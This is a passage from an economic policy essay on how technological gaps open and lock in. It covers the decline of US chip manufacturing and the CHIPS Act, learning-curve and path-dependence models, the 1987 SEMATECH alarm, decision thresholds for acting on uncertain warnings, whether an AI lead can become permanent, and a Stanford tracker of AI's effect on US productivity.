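The loss of the trusted supplier mattered mostly to specialists. In 2015, about when the original contract would have run out, IBM left chip manufacturing and paid GlobalFoundries, a firm owned by Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take over its fabs. Three years later GlobalFoundries decided that the next generation of chips was too expensive to develop, which left the Pentagon with no trusted source of the most advanced chips, as critics of the programme had feared. But IBM's departure had been just as clear a warning, and Congress had not responded to it with subsidies. If the 2018 decision had any effect, it probably gave defence officials a reason to support a bill that others had written.

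The industry suffered a worse setback in July 2020, when Intel announced a long delay to its next manufacturing process. Intel was the last American firm still trying to make the most advanced chips, and it was now clearly behind TSMC. The bill was already before Congress.

The pandemic chip shortage came too late to put the issue on the agenda, although it is the event most people remember and the one that best fits the idea of a focusing event. Congress had authorised the programme by the first days of January 2021, when the shortage at car factories was only beginning. Earlier disruptions from the pandemic may have helped, and Varas and colleagues mention them, along with friction with China, as reasons for new questions about supply chains. The shortage probably mattered most for funding, because it gave members of Congress from car-making states a reason to vote for the money. Even then,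 the law took another year and a half, as the House and Senate argued over a much larger package of trade and research measures.

The shortage was also an odd argument for the law. Carmakers had cancelled orders in 2020 and then found that other customers had taken their place in the queue. Most of the chips they lacked were cheap, older types that the most expensive new fabs do not make. A focusing event can evidently help pass a policy even when the event illustrates a somewhat different problem.

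### Recognition or decision

If the capacity figures are roughly right, policymakers took up to about a decade to notice the decline, because the US share fell fastest in the 1990s and the first official warnings in this series came in 2003. The delay is understandable, since American chipmakers had just recovered from their contest with Japan in the 1980s, sales were excellent, and domestic capacity was growing by almost 13% a year. Regular figures on where the world's fabs were located might have helped policymakers notice several years sooner.

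After 2003, the delay was mainly in deciding to act. The people giving the warnings had usable figures, including a falling share of leading-edge investment and a count of the newest fabs by country. Within months, the Pentagon accepted the diagnosis for its own supplies. The CHIPS and Science Act became law 19 years after Lieberman's speech, and better statistics would have shortened that delay very little.

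It is harder to say how much of the 19 years was a mistake. The White House and most of Congress may never have accepted that the location of factories mattered, in which case part of the delay still counts as a delay in recognizing the problem. Or they may have agreed with Hartwick that a profitable industry needed no help, since design firms were thriving with Asian foundries and consumers got cheap electronics. On that view, the government made a reasonable choice and changed it when relations with China got worse. The American share barely changed after 2010, which supports this view because the trend in total capacity can't explain why Washington changed its mind when it did.

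The danger of relying on Taiwan was known well before 2018. The Defense Science Board had described it in 2005, citing the risk of war with China and the 1999 earthquake, which shut every chip factory in the island's main cluster. At the time, the Pentagon did not know how many of its chips had to come from a trusted source. There is little sign that anyone outside its advisory boards compared the cost of subsidies with the cost of losing access to Taiwan's factories. *Competing Programs*, a paper in a National Research Council volume, describes earlier American measures to help the industry as "improvisations" in response to what other governments did.

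## When a technological gap becomes hard to reverse

A technological gap is locked in to the extent that reversing it costs more than preventing it would have. If the United States could have rebuilt its chip factories as cheaply in 2022 as in 2003, the 19-year delay would have cost it fairly little. A gap can also be large without being locked in. The wide American productivity lead of 1950, for example, soon shrank.

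A small gap can also become locked in. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, to coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes still use the old one. A railway that changed gauge on its own could no longer exchange trains with its neighbours.

### Increasing returns to adoption

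*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), shows how such a state can arise from many small, sensible choices. In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

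In Puffert's numerical example, firms choose between two options, A and B. Each firm gets a payoff of 10 from the option it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the option it chooses. At first each firm follows its own preference, and the lead moves back and forth by chance. If A gets more than 20 adopters ahead, even firms that prefer B do better with A. From then on every firm chooses A, and its lead grows with each choice. The same arithmetic can describe two countries competing for chip factories, if engineers and suppliers gather where factories already stand.

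Suppose country B's government pays firms that prefer B so that they stay. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 per firm is enough to keep them. When A leads by 100, the government must pay just over 8 per firm, or 80 times as much, and a subsidy of 7 achieves nothing. Even the higher payment only stops A's lead from growing on average. To shrink the lead, the government must also attract firms that prefer A, at just over 12 each.

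Arthur noted that both technologies can still survive if the gains from adoption eventually run out. Many of these gains probably do run out, since the hundredth supplier in a region adds less than the tenth.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see lock-in coming. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also argued that if switching costs more than it gains, staying put is efficient. Puffert replies that early adopters often can't tell which option will prove better. The objection gives governments a good reason not to reverse every gap they regret, but it doesn't show that early prevention would have been a waste. Prevention requires foresight, though, which is difficult when statistics are noisy.

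### Learning by doing

Manufacturers' costs also fall with practice. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90% of output can be defective, and experience can bring that below 10%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found that unit cost fell by about 20% on average each time total output to date doubled.

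On that curve, a firm with half the leader's cumulative output has costs 25% higher than the leader's (1/0.8 = 1.25). A firm with a third of the leader's output is 1.58 halvings behind, so its costs are 42% higher (1.25^1.58 = 1.42).

This calculation assumes that firms learn nothing from each other. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned roughly a third as much from another firm's output as from the same amount of its own, even if the other firm was abroad. The last column of the table includes this shared learning for an industry of two firms.

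| Follower's cumulative output, relative to the leader's | Extra unit cost, no shared knowledge | Extra unit cost, with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 25% | 11% |
| One third | 42% | 18% |
| One tenth | 110% | 32% |

The disadvantage also shrinks if the follower can match the leader's output. Suppose the leader has made 3 million chips and the follower 1 million, with no shared knowledge. After each makes another 3 million, the follower's costs are only 14% higher, and after each makes another 9 million instead, they are 6% higher. But the follower has to sell those chips at the leader's price, which means years of losses that a government or a patient investor would have to cover. If the follower instead keeps making a third as many chips as the leader, its costs stay 42% higher.

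A new generation of chips may give followers a fresh start. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over weakly from one generation to the next, in only two of the seven generations. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found more carry-over in contract chipmaking between 2004 and 2019, which would let the leader begin each generation ahead. They estimated a similar learning rate, about 22%, and found that a lot of knowledge crossed borders. Their data identify only the country where each chip was made, so they had to treat each country as one firm.

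Both studies equate experience mainly with production volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* instead attributes the gains to deliberate efforts to reduce defects, and finds that a firm loses some of what it has learned when it moves a process to another site. A follower with good engineers may therefore learn faster than one would expect from its output.

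### The loss of shared suppliers and skills

A country that stops making a product may lose the skills that the industry's firms and suppliers share, as well as the experience of the firms that made it. *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) calls these shared research, engineering and manufacturing skills an "industrial commons". When a large firm moves production abroad and cuts its costs, rivals follow. Experienced workers leave, students choose other fields, and suppliers lose the customers that kept them in business. A firm that later wants to bring production home can't do so alone, because the suppliers and workers it needs have gone.

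American personal computer brands first hired Asian contractors to assemble circuit boards. The contractors went on to assemble whole machines, then manage the supply chain, and finally design nearly all Windows laptops. The loss of capability in one industry can also spread to new ones. After American firms largely gave up consumer electronics, battery development moved to Asia, and General Motors had to buy the battery for its Chevrolet Volt from South Korea.

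Pisano and Shih rely on case studies they chose to illustrate a decline. They go too far when they argue that an economy without advanced manufacturing will lose its ability to innovate. American chip designers have thrived for decades while Asian factories made their products. The loss of battery manufacturing also turned out to be partly reversible. Pisano and Shih listed advanced car batteries as "already lost" in 2009, but in 2017 Tesla and its Japanese partner Panasonic began making battery cells in Nevada.

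### Were the chip factories lost for good?

In 2003, Lieberman warned that the loss of American chip research, design and factories would soon become "essentially irreversible". He was wrong about design, since American firms still had about 47% of world chip sales in 2022, according to *A Semiconductor Strategy for the United States* (Thomas, 2022).

The new American factories are a better test of his claim about manufacturing. TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024, then postponed it to 2025 for lack of skilled workers, but the plant began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. Goldberg (2024) noted that many observers had expected the project to fail because chipmaking depends so much on accumulated experience. TSMC could bring that experience and engineers from Taiwan.

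The new plants are still expensive, and most are behind the leading edge:

- **Cost.** TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion in March 2025, though the later figure covers many more plants. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan.
- **Output.** The original plan for the first Arizona plant was 20,000 wafers a month, between 1% and 2% of TSMC's total capacity in 2024.
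- **Technology.** TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, two generations ahead of its first Arizona plant. Intel started production on a competing process in Arizona at about the same time.

Other projects are late. Intel announced in 2022 that its Ohio plant would open in 2025, but *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article, now gives 2030. The damage to the commons is one reason for such delays. *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a shortage of skilled workers could slow construction and raise costs. Suppliers' factories are also scattered. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that firms based in the United States, Europe and Japan provide 95% of the equipment and materials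 that American chipmakers buy, but factories in those regions make only 68%.

The Semiconductor Industry Association still expects a large American recovery. The journalist Brian Williams reports in *United States could attract 28% of planned chip investment* (2026) that the association projects the United States will attract about 28% of the world's spending on chip plants and equipment between 2024 and 2032. The projected share of capacity is smaller: in 2024 the association and the Boston Consulting Group forecast that it would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032, and that it would have fallen to 8% without the CHIPS and Science Act. American plants cost more to build, and other countries are also expanding. Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, counts nearly 89 chip plants worldwide that are planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030. The association lobbied for the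 CHIPS Act subsidies, so it has an interest in showing that they worked.

By a rough measure, delay made a response a good deal more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Lieberman put the price of an advanced plant at $3 billion or more, while Thomas put it at up to $20 billion. World chip sales grew about 2.7-fold between 2004 and 2022, so relative to the size of the industry, a plant became roughly two and a half times as expensive. Part of that increase paid for larger plants.

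Lieberman was therefore wrong that factories could not return, though even the share forecast for 2032 is below the 19% the United States held in 2000. He was closer to right about dependence, because the United States got much of its advanced production back by persuading a Taiwanese firm to build there, and that firm still develops its newest processes at home. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A country can often reverse a gap if the leader will share what it knows.

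### Whether a lead in AI can become permanent

A lead in AI could become hard to reverse if a company's models speed up its own research, because each better model would help it build the next one sooner. METR, an independent evaluator, has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Whether this widens a lead depends on who else can use the models.

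Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and AI then doubles the speed of research. The table gives the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower matching it.

| Who gets the faster research | Lag at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| The follower too, but a year later | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
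| Both at once | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

A company that sells its best model to everyone also speeds up its rivals' research. If it keeps that model for its own staff, its position is closer to the one in the first row.

Computing power could also widen a lead through increasing returns, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

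The case for catch-up is that followers don't have to repeat the leader's work. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff and avoid its failed experiments. They can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers.

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead. Training on a stronger model's output, called distillation, is a much better way to approach a leader than to overtake one, because someone has to build the stronger model first. The leader can also restrict access to that model.

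### What falling prices show

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running AI that could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a score was first reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

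Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they roughly halved each year. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate far more text as they reason. Zhu's figure is closer to what a typical buyer pays than Epoch AI's, which describes the best deal available.

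These figures don't measure what a follower must spend to build a frontier model. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run, so the trend need not favour their rivals. The cost of training a model to match an earlier one is more relevant. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that this cost may fall as much as 60-fold a year, but a participant in the discussion considers even 16-fold to 26-fold an overestimate. A distilled model looks especially cheap because its training cost excludes the cost of the model it learned from.

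The evidence on prices suggests that no company will keep a *fixed* capability to itself for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a home computer a year or less behind the frontier. But a company could lose its monopoly on every capability within a year and still stay a year ahead. It might also use a short lead to gain a lasting advantage, such as a military one.

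### Evidence that would settle the question

The two views predict different things about the lag and about who leads.

| Measure | If leads lock in | If followers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Months a follower needs to match each new level | Rises from one level to the next | Stays level or falls |
| Cost of matching last year's best model, relative to followers' budgets | Rises | Falls |
| Company in first place | Stays the same | Changes from time to time |

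The evidence so far is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and DeepSeek 1,424, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time. But the gap between the best models and those that anyone can download reopened in 2025, after nearly closing the year before. Votes on everyday questions may also miss differences that matter in research, and no public ranking includes models that companies have not released.

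The most informative test of whether rivals could catch up on their own would be for the leader to cut off their access to its models. If their lag then grew sharply, their earlier progress would have depended on the leader's cooperation. If the lag barely changed, they could probably catch up without it.

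## False alarms and how much evidence to require before acting

People remember the cases of American chips and machine tools because the losses turned out to matter, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem that governments respond late. Few people write histories of gaps that closed on their own or did little harm. If most gradual gaps are like that, a government that waits for more evidence may be acting sensibly, and will look foolish only in the cases that historians later choose to study.

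Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it, adds to the problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not. Similarly, anyone who knows what happened to American chip factories will find Lieberman's 2003 speech more convincing than most senators did.

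A fairer test is an alarm that seems to have been false. The best-known example is the American fear of Japan in the 1980s.

### The warning of 1987

In February 1987 the Defense Science Board (1987) warned that the American chip industry was in grave danger. Its task force had heard about 50 expert witnesses over ten months. The task force argued that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that this technology depended on electronics, which depended on chips. It also argued that leadership in chips required high-volume production for the commercial market, and that American firms were losing that market. It concluded that the armed forces would soon depend on foreign suppliers for the best chips.

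| Market | US share, early to mid-1970s | US share, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to other firms | nearly 60% | under 45% |
| All chips, including those firms made for their own use | 67% | 50% |
| Memory chips (DRAMs) sold to other firms | nearly 100% | under 5% |
| Chip-making equipment | over 90% | under 50% |

The board focused mainly on memory chips because they were the hardest to make competitively, and it expected production of other chips to follow them abroad. It proposed a manufacturing consortium that would receive about $200 million a year from the Pentagon for five years.

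The government responded quickly this time. In 1986 it signed a trade agreement with Japan to limit cheap chip imports and open the Japanese market. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, American firms founded a consortium called SEMATECH in August 1987, and Congress authorised the Pentagon to take part that December. The government paid about $100 million a year, half of SEMATECH's budget, and the 14 member firms paid the rest.

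American chipmakers lost 19 percentage points of world market share in the 1980s and rebounded over the next ten years, according to their trade association (SIA, 2025). By 2025 they had 53.4% of world sales (Opportimes, 2026). Japan's economy went into a long slump in the early 1990s, and its output per hour has since fallen further behind America's.

The board's forecast failed because other chips did not follow memory chips abroad as it had expected. American firms never regained their old dominance in memory, but they stayed ahead in microprocessors, which became a larger part of the market. The board had recorded this lead and expected it to shrink.

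The forecast of military dependence was more accurate. American Compass' *A Guide to the Semiconductor Industry* (2021), which argues for government support, quotes a national commission on AI that found the United States "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the most advanced chips. But that finding came 34 years after the warning, and the main suppliers were in Taiwan and South Korea, not Japan. The 1987 alarm was therefore partly right about supply, although it was mostly wrong about sales.

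### Whether SEMATECH caused the recovery

The alarm may also have looked false because the government acted on it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* argues that federal intervention rescued the industry. But the Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* argues that neither SEMATECH nor the pressure on Japan achieved lasting success, and that they mainly helped Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers take business from Japanese ones.

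*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared SEMATECH members with other American chip firms. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership cut a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or $300 million a year across all members. They concluded that members had stopped duplicating each other's research, and firms have good reason to avoid such duplication without a subsidy. Productivity varied too much from year to year to show whether membership affected it.

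Irwin and Klenow also suggested that the fall in the dollar, the trade agreement and the shift from memory chips to microprocessors might explain most of the recovery. Profits began to rise in 1988, which was too soon for much of SEMATECH's research to have paid off.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious errors in this study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and 12 of the 71 firms in their sample were not directly involved in making chips. After adding firms and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found some signs that members spent less on research, but with very wide margins of error. They put more weight on members' decision to keep paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and to pay more than before. Members evidently found SEMATECH useful, though they might have recovered without it.

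SEMATECH's budget was also small, at about $200 million a year, or roughly 6% of what the firms in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991. SEMATECH probably helped a little, but less than exchange rates and the growing market for microprocessors. The trade agreement was also part of the government's response, so if it brought about the recovery, the response partly worked. But the agreement also raised the price of memory chips for American computer makers.

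### Kennedy's forecast after 14 years and after 30

The historian Paul Kennedy gave a broader warning in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, also published in 1987. He expected economic power to keep shifting from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe towards Japan and China. He also feared that military spending would crowd out the investment America needed for growth.

Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, judged that only Kennedy's forecast about Russia had held up. The American economy grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1983 to 1989 and 3.6% from 1992 to 1999, while Japan stagnated. Nau argued that Kennedy had overlooked domestic policy, including the Reagan administration's deregulation and its success against inflation. But America's share of world GDP kept declining during this revival, only more slowly.

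Kennedy chose not to reply, and suggested that waiting another decade or so might be a better test. He was right to ask for more time on China. Nau thought Chinese growth had slowed to 3–4% a year and that the "Asian Miracle" had "aborted", but China's economy then grew by around 10% a year for a decade. Kennedy was still wrong about Japan. So the number of false alarms in any list depends partly on when someone counts them.

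### Whether a falling share does any harm

A warning can also be accurate about a trend but wrong about the damage. For example, a country's share of one industry may fall because its workers have moved to work they do better.

Suppose an hour of American work produces either 10 memory chips or 20 units of software, while an hour of Japanese work produces 10 of either. The two countries trade 15 units of software for 10 chips. If the United States moves an hour of work from chips to software, it can trade 15 of the extra 20 units for the chips it no longer makes and keep the other 5. Japan also gains 5 units of software by moving an hour of work from software to chips. America's share of chip production falls, and both countries are better off.

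In *Competitiveness*, the economist Paul Krugman (1994) argued against the whole idea of national "competitiveness" on the grounds that living standards depend almost entirely on a country's own productivity. He tested this with command GNP, which values exports by the imports they can buy. Command GNP grows more slowly than output if foreign competition forces a country to sell its exports more cheaply.

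| Period | US output per hour, yearly growth | US command GNP per hour, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

Slower productivity growth at home accounted for 91% of the slowdown in command GNP. Foreign competition could have explained only the small remainder.

Krugman also listed the dangers of a false alarm: wasted public money, a possible trade war, and worse policy in areas unrelated to trade. Fear of the Soviet Union in the 1950s had led to spending on highways and science teaching, but also on bomb shelters. An academic reply, *The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness*, argues that Krugman misread what policymakers meant by "competitiveness" and exaggerated its link with protectionism.

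In a later article, *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, Krugman (1996) accepted that increasing returns can keep an industry where it started, but he thought governments could gain little by trying to exploit this.

Security is a better objection to Krugman than lost factory jobs, because he was writing about living standards and conceded that countries also compete for status and power. According to ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022), President George H. W. Bush's chief economist, Michael Boskin, supposedly asked how potato chips differ from computer chips. One difference is that a country can go a year without potato chips much more easily than without computer chips.

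Suppose buying computer chips abroad saves a country $2 billion a year but carries a 2% annual chance of a cut-off that would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion a year, twice the saving. Firms will still buy the foreign chips, because each firm keeps its own saving and bears only a small part of the national loss.

This argument does not justify protecting a whole industry's market share. The Defense Science Board itself said that buying particular chips abroad was not a critical problem if American factories could replace them in time. Stockpiles or a second supplier may be enough.

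### How likely a problem must be before acting

A government can rarely be certain that a gap is real and harmful, so it needs to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real. If the problem is real and the government acts, the country gains *B*, the net benefit after paying for the response. If the government acts needlessly, the country loses *C*. Acting is better on average than doing nothing when

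*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *C* is 10 and *B* is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. At a probability above 10%, the government should act even if the problem is probably not real, because missing a real problem would do far more harm than responding needlessly.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 and brings 100 if the problem is real | 10 | 90 | 10% |
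| The same, but works only half the time | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The same as the first, but also starts a trade dispute that costs 50 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Policymakers should require more evidence before acting when they doubt that a programme like SEMATECH would work, and less when lock-in would make a gap hard to reverse later, because acting in time is then worth more.

The probability depends on how common real problems are, known as the base rate, as well as on how good the warning system is. Suppose that one alarm candidate in ten is real, and that a test catches 80% of real problems but also flags 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

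| | Test gives an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms, about 31%, are real, but that is well above the 10% threshold, so the government should act on every alarm. It gains 80 × 90 and loses 180 × 10, for a net gain of 5,400. Acting on all 1,000 candidates would gain nothing overall, because the gain of 100 × 90 would equal the loss of 900 × 10.

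A government that follows this rule correctly will respond needlessly more than twice for every time it responds to a real problem. Critics will be able to cite many examples of waste, as they can cite many examples of neglect when a government waits. They should judge either government's decisions by what the evidence justified at the time.

Nobody knows what share of suspected technological gaps are real. If only one candidate in 50 were real, the same test would give 16 true alarms and 196 false ones. Only 7.5% of alarms would then be true, and the full response would no longer be worthwhile. To estimate the real share, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known.

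Whether to act on an alarm depends as much on the kind of response as on the probability that the alarm is real. A 31% probability would justify the first two responses in the table above, but not the one that starts a trade dispute. Hufbauer and Jung reviewed 18 cases in *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020* and found that support for research had by far the best record, while import protection usually failed to create a competitive industry.

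SEMATECH cost the federal government roughly $800 million over eight years. Subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act are approaching $200 billion, according to Hufbauer and Hogan's *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*. A programme that costs about 250 times as much needs stronger evidence or a much larger benefit.

### What cheap first steps change

A government can also pay for better information before it acts. Suppose a study costs 1 and reveals for certain whether a problem is real. With the original costs and a 31% chance that the alarm is real, acting at once is worth about 21 on average. Doing the study first and acting only if the problem is real is worth about 27. The study is therefore better unless the delay reduces the benefit of acting by more than about 19.

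A cheap study also makes weak warnings worth following up. The study is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above about 1%, so an alarm with a 7.5% chance justifies the study, though not the full response.

Real studies are less conclusive, and some add nothing. Suppose the government repeats the original test with new data, so that the errors in the two tests are independent. A second alarm raises the probability from 31% to 64%, while no alarm lowers it to 10%, exactly the threshold for acting. Acting is at least as good as not acting after either result, so the second test has no value because it can't improve the decision, and waiting years for it could do harm.

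In 1987 the Pentagon lacked some data on its dependence on foreign suppliers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987) complained that few military programme offices recorded this dependence beyond the country a finished device came from. A survey of the suppliers for the main weapons could have shown which chips American factories were able to replace in time.

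## Measuring whether AI is changing productivity

Governments' main question about AI is whether it has begun to raise productivity. A country that gets this benefit early could open a lead over the others. The United States has the most data on this, but economists there still disagree.

The Transformation Tracker, a public web page that grades 12 US economic series every month, is the most systematic attempt to settle whether AI is changing productivity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains how it works. The lab, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson directs, is looking for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster.

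### Nordhaus's tests and the 12 indicators

The tracker builds on *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), in which William Nordhaus asked whether information technology might push the economy past a point after which growth keeps accelerating. Today every extra machine needs people to work with it, so labour limits growth. If machines could do nearly all the work, including making more machines, that limit would disappear. Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy was approaching that point, and the Stanford lab kept three of them.

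| Sign | Kept? | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes | |
| Capital easily replaces labour | No | Hard to estimate regularly |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Could go either way |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | No | No regular estimates |

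The fifth sign is ambiguous because machines may pile up before they raise output much, but each would later produce far more. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that in an early version of the tests, productivity was not accelerating, though capital's share of income was rising modestly.

The lab added other series that should rise in a transformation. Interest rates, for example, should rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The table shows the grades from 1 July 2026.

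| Indicator | Grade |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, suppliers included | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information technology's share of business equipment | Mild |
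| Software's share of the stock of software and research | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The two measures that include suppliers count payments to capital all along the supply chain. Suppose that out of every $100 spent on a phone, $30 goes to the maker's capital, $30 to its workers and $40 to parts suppliers, who pay three-quarters of their $40, or $30, to capital. Capital's share is then $60 out of $100, or 60%. A share of 100% would mean machines were making machines without any human labour.

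In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven neutral grades, three mild and two strong. The readings had barely changed by July, when the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

### How the tracker grades a series

The lab applies the same procedure to every indicator:

1. It converts each share *s* into ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit, so that shares can be treated like growth rates.
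2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
3. It simulates many artificial histories from that trend and refits the trend to each one, because the original estimate could be wrong.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 for each history, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A result from the 80th to the 95th percentile is mild evidence, and anything higher is strong. A result at or below the 20th percentile is evidence against transformation.

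Some series will get high grades by chance. If all 12 had stayed at their 2010 levels apart from random variation, an average of 2.4 would be graded mild or strong, including 0.6 graded strong. In the July reading, six were graded mild or strong, including two graded strong, which is more than chance would usually produce. But there is another reason for the high grades, in the fourth step.

### When an old trend counts as new evidence

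The lab holds the trend flat from 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old rate will eventually leave the simulated range. Suppose capital's share of income was 40% in 2010 and rises by 0.25 points a year, with random variation of 1.5 points. The threshold for strong evidence is then about 42.5%, and the share reaches it in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. If the lab extended the old trend instead, the expected share in 2026 would be 44%, and a strong grade would require about 46.5%.

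The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this rule deliberately, partly so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. The rule is defensible for measuring how close the economy has come to running without labour, because slow progress towards that point still matters, but it is a flaw when judging whether AI has changed anything. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows a break that AI could have caused.

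The longer record of workers' share of income, which falls as capital's share rises, supports this reading. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the decline from 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60% and 65%. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Much of the fall therefore came before generative AI existed.

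The same rule makes the test stricter for productivity, because productivity growth slowed between 1997 and 2019, which makes its 2010 trend higher than its 2019 trend. Suppose the fitted trend was 1.8% in 2010 and yearly growth varies around it by about one percentage point. Growth would have to reach about 2.7% for a mild grade and 3.5% for a strong one. If AI permanently raised US growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, productivity would still get a neutral or lower grade in about two years out of three.

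A lasting rise of 0.7 points in one country is as large as the long-run gap in productivity growth between the United States and the EU. The tracker could therefore miss the sort of change that produces a gradual divergence. The lab could make the tracker better at detecting such changes by publishing a second grade for each series, measured against the old trend extended forward.

### The claim of a take-off in February 2026

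Brynjolfsson thought the change in productivity was already visible. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade. He argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

The estimate relied on two new figures. Statisticians had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters expected the economy to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

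The second figure was out of date within days. On 20 February the official estimate of fourth-quarter growth was 1.4%, held down partly by a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* then put productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. It also offered other explanations for the gap between output and jobs. One was that tighter immigration policy had removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low, which raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive.

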